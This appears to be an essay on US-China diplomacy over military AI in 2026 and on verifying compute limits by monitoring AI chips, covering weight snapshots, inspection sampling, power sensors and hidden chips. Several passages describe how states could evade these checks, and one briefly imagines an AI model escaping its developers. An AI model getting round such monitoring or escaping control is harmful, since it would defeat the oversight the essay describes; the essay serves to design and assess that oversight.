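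The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he worded in several ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. A general who approves an attack in which drones then pick their own targets would keep the last promise but probably break the first.

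China's account of the meeting does not confirm any of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it could equally refer to a civilian model that escapes its developers' control. China therefore publicly endorsed a broad principle, but the specific military promise rested on one American official's description. The Lima statement had firmer support because both governments put the same commitment in writing.

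Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three leaders issued a declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, does not mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to extend the Lima commitment to Russia, which built Perimeter.

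### The case that talk cannot ease this rivalry

A sceptic can accept that all these agreements are sincere and still expect them to change very little. A state that planned to dominate the world with AI could have signed every one of them and kept its chips, its models and its plans, and nobody could have caught it breaking a rule. Signing therefore doesn't show that a state has no such plan. Even the Lima commitment probably required neither government to change its plans.

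A deeper objection is that the two governments want incompatible things. Confidence-building measures can help states that arm out of fear, but they do much less when each state wants to be ahead. American officials have been open about wanting to win. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After agreeing to the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If Washington's preference for winning is settled, the rivalry is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a better hotline would not change either side's incentive to race.

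Sceptics can also point to what the two governments did around the summits. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

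On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new rule extended to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. It took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the leaders, but no settlement of the dispute over chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still let them buy, because China was trying to build its own.

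This is good evidence of mistrust but weaker evidence of opposed aims. Even if both states wanted only to be safe and would prefer restraint, the security dilemma predicts that the United States would restrict chips for fear of what China might do with more computing power, and that China would try to stop depending on American suppliers. Trump's remark about preserving leadership is stronger evidence of opposed aims because it concerns what he wants and not just what he fears, though a government may also want a lead as insurance. The best test would be an offer of mutual restraint that each side could check. Neither government has made one, so it is hard to know whether either would accept it.

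Many sceptics would rather rely on a technological lead. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would also give the United States time to make its systems safe, whereas in a close race everyone would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Unlike a promise, a lead does not depend on the rival's honesty. But a lead large enough to reassure Washington could provoke the pre-emptive attack that Patell and Guest fear. A lead also would not stop a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

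The other alternative is deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, extend to physical attacks on data centres. The idea does not require goodwill, so it suits states whose aims conflict. But each state would have to know how far its rival's project had got, and AI is hard to observe from outside. A state that misjudged its rival's progress could attack a harmless project or wait until there was nothing left to deter. The victim would also need a way to learn that the sabotage was limited and not the start of a war. Deterrence would therefore work better with monitoring and a crisis channel.

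### Chinese doubts about "responsible use"

Scepticism extends beyond Washington. The rules in the Political Declaration closely resemble principles the Pentagon had already adopted in 2020, so following them required little change from the United States. They also left out American chip controls, which Chinese officials have complained about at almost every meeting. To Beijing, "responsible use" can look like a set of rules that lets the leading military power keep its advantage and judge everyone else's conduct. China emphasised different concerns in a 2021 position paper for the UN, opposing the use of AI to seek military superiority or undermine other countries' sovereignty.

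The same complaint came up before the Shenzhen meeting. A China Daily editorial, *Dialogue and cooperation between China and the US on AI help to manage risks* (2026, in Chinese), supported talks but accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. A few days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that states should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the news outlet Jiemian's *All parties should work together on AI development and governance* (2026, in Chinese).

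These objections also serve China's interests. China is behind in chips, so it gains if the world sees chip controls as a breach of good faith. A promise not to seek superiority would also be even harder to check than a promise to test weapons. Still, the complaint is right about a real weakness in the declaration. One side wrote the rules to fit its existing practice, so the other side has little reason to believe that the first has given anything up.

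### What defenders expect from small steps

Defenders of the agreements mostly accept that they contain little of substance, but argue that repeated contact might help in a crisis. Officials who already know each other can ask a question quickly and have some basis for judging the answer. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis in September on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold it back.

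An incident warning can also be useful to a government that does not trust the sender. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American model has escaped and lists the internet addresses the model is using. Beijing may suspect that the escape was deliberate, but it can still block the addresses and see whether the intrusions stop. It can check much of the message immediately, unlike a promise about future wars. This works only if the sender includes such details, and each government may hesitate to reveal how its companies' models behave.

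Cold War history gives the defenders some support. The Stockholm Document came only five years after the Zapad-81 exercise gave reason to think the Helsinki process had failed. But Stockholm owed a great deal to Gorbachev's coming to power, and many modest first steps, such as the Geneva talks of 2024, never lead to a second.

The strongest recent evidence for the defenders is that US-Chinese contacts continued through a serious quarrel. Xi visited Washington even after the US government accused Chinese companies of large-scale copying. The US tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called there for closer communication on AI safety. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement. Both governments seem able, for now, to keep talking about accidents while they fight over chips. Soviet and American naval officers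 did roughly the same after the invasion of Afghanistan, but they had a fixed annual review where they went through a record of incidents. The US-Chinese incident channel has no published procedure of that kind, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether anyone has used it yet.

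## The case for verification by monitoring AI chips

An incident channel cannot tell Washington whether Beijing is secretly training a more powerful model, or tell Beijing the same about Washington. That calls for verification. Code and data are poor places to look for evidence, because people can copy and hide them easily. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed starting from the chips. (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.)

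A training run sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing data on chips. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips are expensive, need a lot of power and cooling, and come from a few factories, so governments may be able to count them.

An AI inspectorate would have to find out how chips had been used, as well as count them, because the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with them. An AI inspectorate could enforce rules that limit the total computing power (compute) used in a training run, restrict the training data, or forbid models that score too high on tests of dangerous abilities.

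### From the chip to the training record

In the first stage, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The owner would store this weight snapshot, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short fingerprint that matches the snapshot without revealing its contents.

A fingerprint does not show how the weights were produced, so in the second stage the developer keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would instead pick a few short stretches, repeat the recorded steps from one saved copy, and check whether the result is close to the next. They cannot expect an exact match, because small hardware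 variations change the result even when the transcript is accurate.

Checking transcripts is the least finished part of the design. Researchers had fooled some of the methods available in 2023, and Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. He suggests, among other things, that developers register a fingerprint of their data and settings before the run starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record.

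The third stage tracks the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to even narrower bottlenecks at ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and at the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. An international body would follow each chip from the factory to its owner and enter it in a register. Inspectors would then visit a random sample, check the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for tampering. The visits matter because a state that possesses a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections, but would find it hard to do so without leaving physical traces.

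Inspectors would learn who owns which chips and whether the runs they examined followed the rules, while the data, the weights and the developer's methods would stay secret. The developer would first hand over only fingerprints of the transcript, and later load the full transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that is cut off from outside networks. The cluster would check that the files match the fingerprints, rerun the chosen segments, run the agreed tests and report whether the developer passed.

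### How many chips to check

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each random check has a 5 per cent chance of landing on one of those chips. The chance that 60 checks all miss is 0.95^60, or a little under 5 per cent, so 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the run.

This assumes that each of the 5,000 chips holds a snapshot taken after the run had passed the legal limit. If only half of them do, each check has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, and inspectors need about 119 checks for the same confidence. The share of chips that hold a snapshot depends on how often they record one. Shavit assumes that each chip does so at random times, on average once every ten days. The chance that a chip has recorded at least one snapshot in 30 days is then 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. At an average of once every 43 days, it falls to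 about half. Frequent snapshots make cheating easier to catch, but each time a chip pauses to record one, it can hold up all the other chips working on the same run.

If the 5,000 chips are missing from the register, sampling finds nothing, however many checks the inspectors make.

Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations. Catching such a run within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the inspectorate would need about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

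The estimate already needs revising. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The number of checks is proportional to the number of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. With twice as many chips of the speed Shavit assumed, the inspectorate would need about 460 people. The strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, which would raise the figure to about 4,600. Governments could afford that. The burden on developers may matter more, since they would have to store the transcripts and put up with the pauses. Shavit did not know how large this burden would be, but he thought developers would accept an extra 1 per cent on their computing bill much more easily than 20 per cent.

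### Adding other kinds of evidence

Shavit's design fails if a state can secretly disable the logging on its chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore look for several largely independent checks, so that one could fail without ruining the rest. In their scheme, inspectors must confirm four things: that a state has described its computing truthfully, that the work it describes follows the rules, that its known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part.

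| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential checks | Early versions exist | States must trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Needs development | Probably needs trusted clusters |
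| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. For example, a state that can keep a weapons programme secret may also be able to keep its engineers quiet.

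Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how soon some of the tools could be ready, assuming strong political support. They think it would take governments less than a year to set up a register of chips and send inspectors to count them. Chips that report their rough location, by timing their replies to servers around the world, would take two to four years, and tamper-evident chips one to five.

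Their main argument is that inspectors and cameras inside a data centre can already do much of what secure chips might one day do remotely, if the host government lets them in. In one promising method, inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit the speed of the connections between groups, without needing to see any code. The chips could still run finished models, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The limits might be too tight for models that handle images or video, which would hurt honest users, and new training methods might make the limits less effective.

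### What researchers have tested

Parts of these schemes now exist. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests, using security features already in some chips. They warn that attackers could probably break the current versions.

The physical sensors have advanced furthest in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two earlier experiments that tried to tell training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into a chip and were right 97 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip itself and were right 98 per cent of the time. Both methods did much worse against some attempts to disguise the training.

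Kimpson recorded a single Nvidia H200 doing permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise forbidden work. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he mixed 188 bursts of training into permitted work, the software caught them all, typically within three seconds. The method relies on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the recording is bad, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

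The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raise alarms at once, since a large run needs thousands of chips. Nobody has shown that this works in a real data centre, and Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards.

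A government might refuse to let foreigners attach a sensor to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter for the whole building, where the signs of training are still visible but harder to pick out. Detecting training does not reveal how much computing a state has done, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tightly power readings can limit that figure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides would have to trust.

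### Checks that expose too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help its rival defeat it. If no level of access can both assure the rival and keep the inspected state secure, both states will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

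AI makes the trade-off harsher in one respect. The inspectors who watched Soviet exercises under the Stockholm Document could not acquire the weapons they saw, but a rival that copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may come to guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Shavit's fingerprints and trusted cluster are meant to answer this objection by letting inspectors get a result without seeing the files. The answer is good in principle, but each side has to believe that the other has not tampered with the cluster, and Scher and Thiergart call building such a facility "a tall order". The chips raise the same worry. China would have to trust that American-designed chips, which include many of the leading ones, contained no secret means of spying, and the United States would have to trust chips from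 Huawei. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the security components so that each side can check them for hidden features, but says that preventing sabotage during manufacture is beyond the scope of his proposal.

An enemy could use even a register of chips to find out which buildings to bomb. That would matter more if states adopted the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar danger. The comparison is fair for disclosing locations, and it suggests that governments could begin with registers and chip counts, which reveal much less than training records do.

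### Hidden chips and cheaper training

A register made today would be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Some of these may simply belong to small firms. Smugglers could add to the untraced chips unless governments secure every step between factory and data centre. Many older chips also lack the features that Shavit's logging needs.

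Intelligence agencies could search for data centres instead. Satellites can usually spot one with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, unless its owner has tried to conceal it, but they are much less likely to spot smaller ones. At its full rated speed, a centre of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Real runs are less efficient, and at 40 per cent of the rated speed the same run would take more than nine months.

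This gap used to seem tolerable because people expected the most advanced models to need far more computing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. According to IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese), these included some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said many recent gains came from better algorithms, and progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier figure. Under the same assumptions, the centre with 10,000 chips could finish a run of that size in about a month.

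On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. McCandlish spoke only of most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov's reply is correct but incomplete, because better algorithms will later let smaller runs reach the same abilities.

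Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress, but this looks difficult. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past advances and finds that half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes keeping forbidden new methods off monitored chips, but acknowledges that small secret data centres could still use them.

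A more promising response is to limit what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, and Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. But inspectors with a trusted cluster could measure loss, or run other tests, on any model a state declared. Shavit's design allows for such rules, though they would not help with a model trained on hidden chips.

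Baker and colleagues want monitoring to cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They do not expect monitoring to hold dangerous abilities back for ever, so the case for it depends on how long it can delay their spread. A state with only hidden chips would probably still trail one that could use all its chips openly, but the Anthropic figures suggest the delay may be shorter than Shavit had reason to expect in 2023.

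Smuggling and the spread of cheaper methods are also reasons to begin soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could develop checks while enforcing its own export controls and later use them for international agreements. It rates on-site inspection as well established but invasive, and location checks based on signal delay as new but not invasive. A chip's location alone would not show who was using it, because companies can rent computing power abroad. China may also be reluctant to accept these checks in an agreement on mutual restraint, because the United States would have built them to keep chips out of China.

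### What chips cannot show

Counting compute reveals little about how an army uses a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them without leaving a trace, and can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict the use of weapons data in training large models, but note that small models are often enough for narrow military tasks. Two countries could therefore obey every limit on training and still put unreliable software into their drones.

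The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are even harder to verify by monitoring chips. The location and history of every chip in a country would not show how that country orders a launch. A rival could check this only if the country opened its nuclear command system to inspection. Few secrets are more dangerous to share, because an enemy who understood the system would know better how to disable it in a first strike.
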